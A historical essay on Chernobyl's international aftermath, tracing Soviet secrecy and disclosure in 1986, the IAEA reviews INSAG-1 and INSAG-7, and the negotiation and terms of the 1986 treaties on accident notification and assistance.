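# Chernobyl's international aftermath and the limits of nuclear cooperation after the accident

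## Nuclear cooperation before April 1986, and two kinds of lesson an accident can teach

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in northern Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire. Winds carried radioactive material over Scandinavia within two days and over much of Europe afterwards. Before the end of September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had negotiated and signed two treaties on nuclear accidents at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that it is not diverted to weapons. International safety reviews of power plants multiplied over the next decade, and in 1994 states concluded a Convention on Nuclear Safety. Some accounts also credit the accident with changing how Soviet leaders thought about secrecy and nuclear arms, though others dispute this.

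Chernobyl's aftermath bears on whether rival states come to want restraint after a disaster or only agree on better procedures. Governments draw a procedural lesson when they change how they handle an accident (whom to warn, how to send help, who may review a plant) but keep their aims and programmes. A revaluation of restraint is a change in what governments want, which leads them to accept limits on an activity they had thought worth pursuing. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, since either may result in a treaty and a new committee in Vienna.

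### Why a reactor accident is a foreign matter

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and many of the fragments are radioactive. In normal operation they stay inside the fuel and its metal cladding. If the fuel overheats and breaks up, gases such as xenon and volatile elements such as iodine and caesium escape most readily. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but people take it in quickly, mainly through milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years and stays in soil and food. Heat lifts the radioactive material into the air, wind carries it, and rain washes it down in patches, so a district a thousand kilometres away can receive more than one much nearer the plant.

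A government downwind of a nuclear accident cannot stop the release, but it can tell people to stay indoors, hand out iodine tablets and take cows off pasture. These measures work best before the cloud arrives or soon after, so the government first needs information, and the state with the damaged reactor holds most of it. This was already known before 1986. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) quote a group of experts who wrote in 1982 that an accident near a border could have serious effects in the neighbouring country, and that a neighbour without nuclear installations would have only a limited capability to deal with them. The guidelines also list weather conditions among the information to share in an emergency, because forecasters need them to work out where the release will go.

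### Learning, and the depth of an agreement

At about the time of the accident, political scientists had begun to distinguish kinds of learning by governments. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) separated simple learning, in which a government uses new information to change its means but not its aims, from complex learning, in which it recognises conflicts among its aims and reorders them. A ministry's learning is simple if it installs a direct line to its neighbours but keeps building the same reactors, and complex if it concludes that it no longer wants those reactors. The distinction resembles the "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning of the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, whom Nye cites.

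In a later review of the concept, Jeffrey Knopf makes the same distinction between a change of means and a re-evaluation of ends. He also questions whether a collective such as a state can learn at all, as opposed to the individuals who run it. This matters for the Soviet case, since a general secretary may change his mind while the ministries under him do not. Knopf adds that, for reducing the chance of nuclear war, one has to consider whether learning is shared across countries. That seems right for restraint in general, since a government that holds back alone may fall behind.

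Crises sometimes change what governments do. In a later essay, *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) described learning by large organisations as "lumpy and discontinuous". His main example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. After coming close to war, Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew lessons about cooperation, and talks on banning atmospheric nuclear tests followed. But Nye also pointed out that early steps in nuclear cooperation encouraged later ones even though the relationship remained competitive. If he is right, a procedural lesson may be valuable as the start of a longer process, although it is impossible to tell from the first step alone whether a second will follow.

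Agreements also differ in how much they require of the states that sign them. Scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to make, and mostly make undemanding ones. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still plays with few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. To account for how demanding a treaty is, they proposed the concept of depth of cooperation. They defined depth as the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures, but measured it by how far the treaty requires states to "depart from what they would have done in its absence". By this measure, a treaty under which a government cuts a tariff it was about to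 cut anyway has no depth.

Downs and colleagues then used a model of two states setting tariffs to show why deep agreements are rare. Acting alone, each state would set a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain from mutual cuts, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts grow, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of keeping the bargain. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to suspend it for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs and interest rate assumed in the model, but the finding that deeper agreements need heavier penalties to sustain them is more general.

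The depth of an agreement does not always match how much a government has learned. A secretive government that commits to reporting every serious accident within hours departs far from its habits, yet it may still want the same reactors and weapons. Conversely, a government that has lost interest in some activity can sign a treaty against it and give up almost nothing, so the treaty will look shallow even though the government's aims have changed greatly. Judging what followed Chernobyl therefore means looking at both what the agreements required and whether states gave up anything they were still pursuing in early 1986.

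### What the IAEA could and could not do

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. From the proposal onward, the agency was meant both to help countries share civil nuclear technology and to check that they did not use it to make weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower's initiative was also an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention from its military uses to its peaceful ones. According to Nye, Atoms for Peace created a powerful lobby for nuclear energy, at home and across borders, which helped provide India with the materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion.

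Reactor safety had a weaker place in this arrangement. IAEA inspectors counted and measured nuclear material, but had no mandate to judge whether an operator ran a plant well. The agency published codes and guides on the siting, design and operation of power reactors, which governments were free not to adopt. Each state was responsible for safety and decided what to tell others. No general treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours of a reactor accident. Röhrlich observes that states chose the instruments against the spread of nuclear weapons that they were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones. Similarly, before 1986 they were willing to accept only advice on reactor safety.

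Some countries made their own arrangements. By the mid-1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had negotiated safety arrangements with 21 countries. The Nuclear Energy Agency, whose 24 industrialised member countries did not include the Soviet Union, ran a system for reporting incidents.

### Three Mile Island

The first severe accident to test this order happened in the United States. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown, made worse by equipment failures and operators who misread what was happening. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area voluntarily amid conflicting official statements.

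President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and the design of control rooms around the people who used them. In December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which wrote standards for running a plant, sent teams to inspect its members and tracked their performance. INPO could not withdraw a licence, so it relied on peer pressure. Members shared the results, so each company could see which plants were badly run, and another meltdown anywhere in the country would have threatened the reputation of them all. The method later became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

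American companies also cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, but this is poor evidence that they had come to value restraint more. Cancellations had begun before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs rose, and the reforms that followed the accident raised costs further. Companies that drop a project because it is no longer profitable have not changed their minds about whether it is worth wanting. Sweden came closer to such a change. Nuclear power was already contentious there, the accident sharpened the dispute, and all three options in a March 1980 referendum included an eventual end to nuclear power. But the decision concerned only Sweden's own reactors and bound no other country.

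Foreign governments mostly studied the accident. The State Department passed the American regulator's reports to other countries, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and safety authorities in many places revised their training and emergency plans. The IAEA reassessed its safety standards, which remained voluntary, and in 1982 began to send teams of foreign experts to plants whose governments invited them. Nobody negotiated a treaty. No appreciable harm had crossed a border, so other states had no grievance to settle, and the United States could fix the failures that the Kemeny commission found without their help.

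### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

Questions of warning and aid nevertheless reached the IAEA's agenda. *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, an undated account of the agency's work, attributes this to the Three Mile Island accident. The connection is plausible, but the history given in the resulting guidelines begins with a February 1982 resolution of the agency's Board of Governors and does not mention the accident. There was also a practical reason, since in reply to a 1982 IAEA questionnaire, 44 of 56 member countries said they might not be able to cope with a major radiation accident alone.

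Experts, including Soviet and American specialists, met in Vienna in the summer of 1982, and their work produced two documents. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) offer model terms for emergency help. States could write them into a bilateral or regional agreement in advance, or adopt them after an accident. The country asking for help keeps overall control on its territory, while the foreign team's leader commands the team. The host pays the helpers' reasonable costs unless the parties agree otherwise, and it defends them against claims for damage. Helpers should not publish anything about their work without coordinating with the host. These terms remove the need to negotiate during an emergency and protect the sovereignty of the state in trouble. Using them does not oblige any state to request, accept,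 offer or provide help. A technical annex adds that outside help is likely to be limited in the first hours and days, so the operator and the country concerned must manage the early phase themselves.

The reporting guidelines of January 1985, INFCIRC/321, cover how states should warn each other. They came from a group that met in May 1984, again with Soviet and American participants. The group thought states should treat an event as reportable if it has caused, or could cause, a release that crosses an international boundary and matters for radiological safety. Under the guidelines, neighbouring states should name contacts who can be reached at any hour, test the lines often and agree in advance on which language to use. After an accident, the affected state should report which facility is involved, what happened and when, what is escaping, the weather and the protective steps it has taken.

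This list is sensible, and much of it anticipates the 1986 treaty on notification, but it assumed a reactor close to a border. As a working test, the IAEA group used emergency planning zones, the areas around a plant for which the authorities prepare protective measures. If a zone crossed the border, the neighbour should be told at once. Planners drew these zones in kilometres or tens of kilometres, so a country a thousand kilometres downwind would have met the group's general definition but not its working test. The group also thought that a neighbour should not normally introduce protective measures earlier, or make them stricter, than the state where the accident happened. That avoids public confusion when both governments are candid, but if the state where the accident happened says nothing, the neighbour would be left waiting for the government with the most reason to conceal the danger.

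Neither document had any depth by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because a state that ignored them broke no obligation. Their contribution was in drafting, since specialists from rival blocs had agreed on definitions, contact points and the division of costs before anyone needed them urgently.

### A precedent between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted a binding duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents, but only those involving weapons. In the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed in September 1971, each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear arms. Each also promised to tell the other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a detonation and create a risk of war, and to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards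 the other. Nye attributes both the agreement and the Moscow–Washington hotline to shared worry about accidents and crises.

The lesson was purely procedural. The agreement removed no warheads, and both governments kept adding to their arsenals through the 1970s. They could agree because a government that stayed silent about an accident put itself in danger. If a Soviet missile went astray, for example, the United States might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. A government with a damaged power reactor faced no such pressure to report it. If it kept quiet, the harm fell first on its own population and then on people downwind.

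## What the Soviet government hid and what it disclosed, April to August 1986

Soviet leaders knew little about the accident for the first day after reactor 4 exploded. By 28 April they knew far more than they published, and by July they had heard things about the reactor that their delegates played down to an international audience in August. What they knew can be compared with what they said because many of the secret papers are now public, a large part of them in translations by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

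### The first reports

In the early hours of Saturday 26 April, engineers at Chernobyl tested whether a turbine, coasting after they shut off its steam, could power the plant's equipment until the diesel generators started. At about 1:23 a.m. the reactor exploded. Later that morning the plant's director, Bryukhanov (1986), reported in secret in *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* that the roof and upper walls of the reactor building had collapsed, one man had died and another was missing. He put radiation in Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived, at 4 to 14 microroentgens a second at 3 a.m. and 2 to 4 by 7 a.m., and described the situation there as normal. Close to the damage, he gave a level of "up to 1000". The regional KGB chief, Bykhov (1986), sent Moscow the same range for Pripyat in *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP* and said that the plant was sealed off.

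Even these figures were not "normal". Four microroentgens a second is about 14 milliroentgens an hour, roughly a thousand times natural background. The reading beside the reactor, equivalent to 3.6 roentgens an hour, was far too low. Gorbachev (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited an estimate of over 20,000 roentgens an hour for the plant during the accident. The plant's ordinary dosimeters could not read above 1,000 microroentgens a second, so Bryukhanov may have reported the top of the scale as if it were a measurement.

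Reports of the accident became more reassuring as they passed up to the leadership. In *About the accident At Energy Block No 4 of Chernobyl NPS* (1986), the first deputy energy minister, Makukhin, told the party's Central Committee the same day that firemen had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m. (Bryukhanov's report had it burning until 6), that staff were cooling the core, and that health officials thought an evacuation unnecessary. In fact the core was exposed to the open air. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) draws on the diary of Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Vorotnikov wrote that Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee secretary for energy, relayed the director's assurance that the reactor was undamaged. The leadership sent a commission to the site under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister.

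The reassurances ended once Shcherbina's party arrived. On Sunday 27 April, about a day and a half after the accident, the authorities moved some 40,000 of Pripyat's 45,000 residents out by bus and left the rest to service the station. Gorbachev later complained to his colleagues that in the meantime people near the plant had held weddings and children had played outdoors. Vladimir Gubarev, a *Pravda* journalist, wrote in a secret letter to the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat had been obvious within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

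According to the documents, Gorbachev's 2011 article overstates how long the leadership was unaware of the explosion. He wrote that it learned of the explosion only on 27 April, but Makukhin had already used the word on the 26th. He also dated the first foreign reports of a radioactive cloud to the 27th and placed the Swedish alarm within hours of the accident, although it came two days later.

### Forsmark, and the statement of 28 April

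On the morning of Monday 28 April, a worker's shoes set off radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm. The Kyiv Post reports that the operations manager received the first message at half past seven. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent about 800 people away from the site.

According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard from Forsmark at about ten. The workers who had set off the monitors had just crossed open ground, while the reactor buildings and chimneys showed nothing abnormal. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast soon reported high readings too, as did laboratories in Finland and Denmark. Five employees of the Swedish nuclear inspectorate recounted in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* that they telephoned the other Swedish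 plants, found less contamination at those further west, and concluded that an easterly wind had brought it in.

The defence research institute ran a network of air samplers for detecting nuclear tests. A bomb creates its radioactive fragments all at once, while fuel in a reactor builds them up over months, so the two leave different proportions of long-lived and short-lived substances. The institute learned of the Forsmark alarm at 12:15, analysed the latest Stockholm filter and found proportions that matched a reactor accident. It already had that morning's wind paths through a computer link to the weather service, and they led back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the institute had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Sweden had worked this out in three hours without any help from Moscow.

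Swedish diplomats then asked Soviet agencies in Moscow what had happened and got no answer. The Option Space, a policy newsletter, writes that Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure. The minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) suggest that this pressure played a smaller part. Gorbachev told the meeting, "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. They agreed to publish an announcement. Nobody in the minutes mentions Sweden, and the latest reading Dolgikh quoted was from nine that morning, so the Politburo had probably decided to issue a statement before the Swedish question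 reached Moscow. The question may still have sped up its release.

According to the minutes, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the others that the cloud had reached Vilnius, at high altitude, the day before, but no one suggested warning the countries across the Baltic. Gromyko did suggest giving special information to "our friends", because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first.

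That evening TASS, the state news agency, reported in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that those affected were receiving help, and that the government had set up a commission. TASS did not give the date of the accident or mention that a whole town had been evacuated. Hours earlier the Politburo had heard of 130 people with radiation poisoning and of 1,000 roentgens near the reactor. Foreign radiation authorities could do almost nothing with the TASS report because it contained little of what the IAEA had asked affected states to report in its 1985 guidelines, such as what was escaping and the wind direction.

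### From May Day to Gorbachev's speech

The following morning, Dolgikh called the situation catastrophic, according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986). The reactor was practically destroyed and the temperature of its fuel was rising. The wind was changing direction, and the commission wanted measurements over a wider area. Two days later, crowds still marched in the May Day parades in Kyiv and Minsk. In Kyiv the KGB was collecting rumours among foreign students and had told its informers to find out who was spreading them.

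Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. American intelligence analysts, who had little information, called the Soviet figure of two deaths "preposterous", but the National Security Archive points out that two was the correct number for the first day.

The Politburo's working group on the accident kept a secret count of casualties. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and parliamentary deputy, had its protocols copied in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. On 6 May there were 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. By 12 May doctors had 10,198 people under in-patient examination, of whom 345 showed symptoms. Hospitals then began to discharge people in large numbers. Yaroshinskaya connects the discharges with the health ministry's decision on 8 May to raise the permitted exposure of the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. The protocols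 do not establish this connection. A limit on public exposure does not determine who is ill, and the hospitals had taken in many people only for examination. But the higher limit shows that the ministry was prepared to let civilians receive much larger doses than its earlier rules allowed.

The leaders of seven industrial countries offered help and asked for information on the cause. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, went to Moscow, and on 9 May the Soviet government told him it was willing to provide information about the accident. On 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion, Gorbachev spoke about it on television. He admitted that it was grave, accused Western governments and newspapers of spreading lies, and proposed an international system of prompt warning, which the two treaties of September would take up. He said that about 300 people were in hospital with radiation sickness.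 This was close to the secret count, but he did not mention the thousands of people under examination.

### Why Moscow kept quiet, and what it cost

Ignorance explains most of the Soviet government's silence on 26 April, when false reports from subordinates misled the Politburo for perhaps a day. It explains little of the later silence. The order to evacuate Pripyat shows that the leadership knew of a serious release by the 27th, yet it published nothing until the evening of the 28th.

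Fear of panic fits this second stage better. Gromyko's remark points to it, as do remarks by two other officials. The KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, told the 28 April session that the population was calm, but added that "only a small circle of people know about the accident". At a later meeting, Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking party secretary, still counted preventing panic as a success. None of them weighed the risk of panic against what people might have done with a warning, such as keeping children indoors or pouring away milk.

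The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, had overseen the design of the RBMK, the graphite reactor type used at Chernobyl. But the station belonged to the energy ministry, whose officials sent some of the earliest false reports. Military secrecy therefore probably contributed less to the two days of silence than to hiding earlier accidents from the people who operated the reactors.

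Sweden lost about a day because of the delay. The first contaminated air arrived on 27 April, and a message sent when Moscow decided to evacuate Pripyat could have arrived by then. Swedish officials had to set limits quickly, using what they called common sense and rule of thumb. They had dairy cows kept indoors wherever fallout on the pasture exceeded 10,000 becquerels of iodine-131 per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay a second). The grazing season had only just begun, and only in the south, which helped keep iodine in dairy milk to a peak of around 200 becquerels a litre, against a limit of 2,000. The authorities never thought iodine tablets necessary. The lasting damage was to reindeer herding. Many reindeer carried more than 10,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, over thirty times the limit for food, which an earlier warning from Moscow could not have prevented.

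Delay was riskier for countries nearer the plant. Poland began giving children iodine on 29 April, when the cloud was already overhead. But the Soviet government did not cause all of the delay. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that national authorities had been unprepared for an accident of this size and had settled during the emergency on criteria they could have drawn up beforehand.

The secrecy harmed Soviet citizens most. In July the Belarusian party leader, Nikolai Slyunkov, told the Politburo that his republic had not received the early radiation data that went to the Ukrainian government. Five years later the deputy prosecutor general wrote to Yaroshinskaya that 160,000 children under seven had been living in the zone worst contaminated with iodine-131. Of the children there, 17 per cent had received more than 100 rem to the thyroid, a dose that substantially raises a child's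 risk of thyroid cancer. A prompt public warning about milk could have reduced many of these doses.

### What the Politburo heard in July

On 3 July Shcherbina presented his commission's findings to the Politburo. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), he put the operators' mistakes first, calling them the "key causal point". He also said that design flaws had turned those mistakes into the largest accident in the industry's history.

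In a chain reaction, neutrons split uranium nuclei, and slow neutrons do this best. In an RBMK, graphite slows them down. Water flowing through tubes past the fuel carries off heat and absorbs some of the neutrons. If the water boils, it turns to steam, which absorbs hardly any. The graphite keeps slowing neutrons, so more of them reach the fuel, the reaction speeds up, and the extra heat boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In most Western power reactors, the water slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the effect had proved twice as strong as the designers had projected.

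Control rods should have been able to stop such a surge, because they absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down when driven into the core. Most RBMK rods also had a length of graphite beneath the absorber, which displaced water from the channel while the rod was raised. The graphite was shorter than the core, so a fully raised rod left a column of water below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out this water before the absorber arrived. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core first grew stronger. The effect of a single rod was small, but on 26 April the operators had raised nearly all of them, leaving the equivalent of 6 to 8 rods in the core where the rules required at least 15, and the emergency button sent all the raised rods down together.

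There had been warnings. In 1975 a power surge in part of a reactor at the Leningrad plant ruptured a fuel channel, and in 1982 an accident destroyed a channel in Chernobyl's first reactor. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he and his staff had never heard of the Leningrad accident. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986), taken by Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, records the energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, admitting that his ministry had studied neither accident. In 1983 physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the perverse effect of the rods directly. The designers knew of the result but had not altered the rods at Chernobyl by April 1986.

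So by early July the leadership had heard of both faults, including the one in the rods. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, makes the same point about the design in general. Valery Legasov, a chemist at the Kurchatov Institute, which had been the reactor's scientific adviser, said at the session that specialists had known of the RBMK's weak spot for 15 years. Asked whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable, Gennady Shasharin, a senior energy official, replied that he had, but that "you will not find it in the papers". Earlier he had said that neither he nor the operators knew the reactor could run away. Both answers protected him, and many others at the session were protecting themselves too. Gorbachev, for example, blamed the ministries for siting decisions that the party leadership had itself approved.

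The Politburo also discussed what to tell foreigners. Shcherbina's experts expected that an international inspection would leave the RBMK "ostracized". Mayorets pointed out that specialists abroad had already modelled the accident, and asked whether they should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev wanted the IAEA and the world informed honestly of everything that was not specifically military, arguing that the West already knew the facts. This was a real change from April, but the military exception was wide because the weapons ministry had developed the reactor.

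The public account lagged behind what the Politburo had been told. After another special session on 19 July, the Politburo announced that the reactor had exploded during poorly prepared and supervised experiments (Los Angeles Times, 1986). According to *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a newspaper report of 21 July preserved in Papers Past, Soviet officials still maintained that graphite reactors were safe, and one expert said the country would go on building them. However, Shcherbina had proposed to the Politburo that it start no new RBMK stations and complete only the six units already under construction.

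### The Vienna meeting and INSAG-1

On 21 May, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to hold a meeting of safety experts on the accident. They met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August under a Swiss chairman, Rudolf Rometsch, and Legasov presented the Soviet report. Delegates who had expected evasion heard a detailed reconstruction of the accident, and many praised its candour. The praise had a basis in the report itself, which the Soviet government had sent in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described how the report admitted the void effect and proposed a more highly enriched fuel to reduce it, which would make the reactors somewhat less economical.

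The delegation was much less open about the rods. It told the meeting that operators must in future keep every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This rule was part of the fix for the fault Shcherbina had described in July, but the delegation did not say that the rods had helped start the surge. Its account of the accident focused on the operators, who had run the reactor with too few rods and switched off protective systems.

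The IAEA repeated that account in its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, which its safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote jointly with the Soviet experts. In Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the report, the reactor had a positive void coefficient and lacked a second containment, but only flagrant violations of the rules could have led to disaster. The magazine adds that Western nuclear spokesmen also emphasised human error because they had to persuade an anxious public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, so Soviet designers and the Western industry had an interest in the same explanation. INSAG could not check it independently because the wreck, the recordings and the surviving witnesses were all under Soviet control.

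The Soviet government also did not extend its openness with foreign specialists to Soviet shoppers. On 22 August, three days before the Vienna meeting began, the Politburo's working group discussed contaminated meat. An attachment to its protocol recommended spreading the meat as widely as possible around the country and mixing it into sausages and tins at one part to ten parts of clean meat. The least radioactive meat measured about 4,000 becquerels per kilogram. Dilution would have brought that meat down to somewhere near Sweden's limit, but the Soviet instruction was secret, whereas Swedes knew their limit.

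### The correction of 1992

INSAG revised its findings in a second report, INSAG-7, which the IAEA published as *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). According to the IAEA, INSAG stood by its general conclusions about the causes but had new information to consider. The second report placed less emphasis on the operators and more on the reactor's design, above all the rods, and on a lack of safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. INSAG also withdrew several accusations after finding that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule in force at the time. One of these was running the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 or more. Shcherbina had listed it among the operators' errors in July 1986, but then mentioned that the rule requiring a shutdown whenever power fell to 700 megawatts was new.

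Specialists continued to dispute what set off the final surge. Nuclear Engineering International set out two views. In the first, the pumps slowed as the turbine ran down, less water reached the core, and boiling spread up the channels until the reaction ran away. In the second, pressing the emergency button caused the surge by sending the rods down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, who went to prison for his part in the accident, argued for the second view in a reply to INSAG-7 in the same magazine. He wrote that the flow of water had fallen by only a tenth during the 36 seconds of the test, and that the automatic regulator had coped, with no rise in power. The recorded times support his account, though he had every reason to blame the reactor. The operator pressed the button at 1:23:40, and the alarms for a runaway rise in power came three seconds later.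 The void effect then amplified whatever rise the rods had started.

If he was right, the operators' last act was to use the reactor's emergency shutdown system, which they had every reason to trust. INSAG could not demand the evidence for this in 1986, but received it around 1991, when Soviet specialists reopened the inquiry themselves.

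## The two treaties of September 1986

A separate group of experts in Vienna finished drafting two treaties ten days before Legasov began his account of the accident there. On 21 May, the IAEA's Board of Governors had ordered both the drafting meeting and the meeting at which Legasov spoke. The drafters had no agreed explanation of why the reactor had exploded, but they did not need one, because rules about warning neighbours and sending help can be the same whatever caused the accident.

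### Four weeks of drafting

Australia had pressed for negotiations since early May, West Germany had urged special sessions of the IAEA's governing bodies, and Gorbachev had called for a prompt warning system in his television speech. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 member states and representatives of ten international organisations met from 21 July to 15 August. L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, chaired the meeting. The experts adopted both draft treaties by consensus, and the Board commended them to the member states on 22 September. The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, opened a special session on 24 September and approved the treaties without a formal vote on 26 September. The Los Angeles Times' *2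 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* reported that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once.

Treaties among this many states usually take years, but these went faster, partly because much of the wording already existed. The IAEA's staff supplied drafts, and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 had settled many of the terms. The American expert recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for a convention until the previous few months.

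Governments with nuclear programmes also saw the treaties as a way to reassure voters and keep those programmes going. The Italian expert told the final meeting that international measures had to make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public, and his Polish colleague said the conventions were necessary for nuclear energy's further development. In September, according to the Los Angeles Times, most delegations said that nuclear energy remained essential to modern economies. Blix told reporters that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's 113 members.

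The treaties also cost little. Brazil's expert welcomed the absence of any financial implications, and Belgium's expert thought that the IAEA should need no extra money to carry out the treaties. The negotiators left out or left vague whatever they could not settle in four weeks, including liability and the meaning of a dangerous release. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

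Each treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, a number that Argentina's expert found worryingly small. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia signed on 26 September without waiting for ratification, and the Notification Convention took effect on 27 October. Until January 1987 it bound only those three states, of which only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. The Soviet Union joined on 24 January 1987 and the United States in October 1988. But most countries with working plants had promised in Vienna to observe the rules from the start.

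The status list in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2023) shows 133 parties. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's count, which includes later accessions, is 136. The parties include 31 countries with operating nuclear power plants. North Korea signed in 1986 and said that it would apply both treaties provisionally, but it has never ratified the notification convention.

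### What a state must report

The duty to warn applies only when all four conditions in Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) are met. The accident must involve a facility or activity on the treaty's list. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed an international boundary or be one that could cross it. It must also be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

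The list is broad and includes plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources used in medicine and industry, and radioactive power supplies in spacecraft. It also includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers reactors in submarines and weapons factories. Austria's expert noted that the treaty covered all military nuclear facilities and activities except weapons and weapon tests. His Australian colleague thought that no earlier multilateral treaty had imposed duties on such a mixture of civil and military activities.

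The condition about safety significance is much weaker, because nobody defined the term. In the IAEA record of the final meeting, the Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. The Dutch expert also saw a difficulty in letting the state where the accident happened decide, at least at first, what counted as significant and how likely it was that another country would be affected.

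As a remedy, Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state also be required to notify others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Outsiders can verify such measures afterwards, as with the evacuation of Pripyat, but they can hardly establish what an official in Moscow believed about the wind. Some experts objected that the Board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with possible effects across borders, and the proposal failed. The Dutch expert accepted Article 1 on the understanding that it already covered any accident serious enough to lead to extensive protective measures outside the plant. In September the Netherlands asked states to report such accidents voluntarily, but the conference referred the idea to the Board for later discussion.

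Once the conditions are met, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected "forthwith", telling them what kind of accident has happened, when and where. The state must then "promptly" supply the details they need to protect their people. It may do both directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on under Article 4. Each party must also name a round-the-clock contact point, which the 1985 guidelines had only recommended. The convention sets no deadline in hours and does not specify whether "forthwith" runs from the accident or from when the authorities understand it.

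Article 5 lists what a state must report. The list largely matches the 1985 guidelines and includes the release, the weather, the protective measures, the results of monitoring and how the accident may develop. A state has to report only what it knows at the time, but it must send updates. It may also supply the data in confidence, which restricts how recipients can use them. Argentina's expert complained that this rule had begun as a promise not to exploit the information for political or commercial ends, and that it might now obstruct legitimate uses. For example, a ministry that received fallout figures in confidence could have cows kept indoors but might have trouble explaining why to farmers. France claimed an implicit right to withhold information that would endanger national security, although the text contains no such exception.

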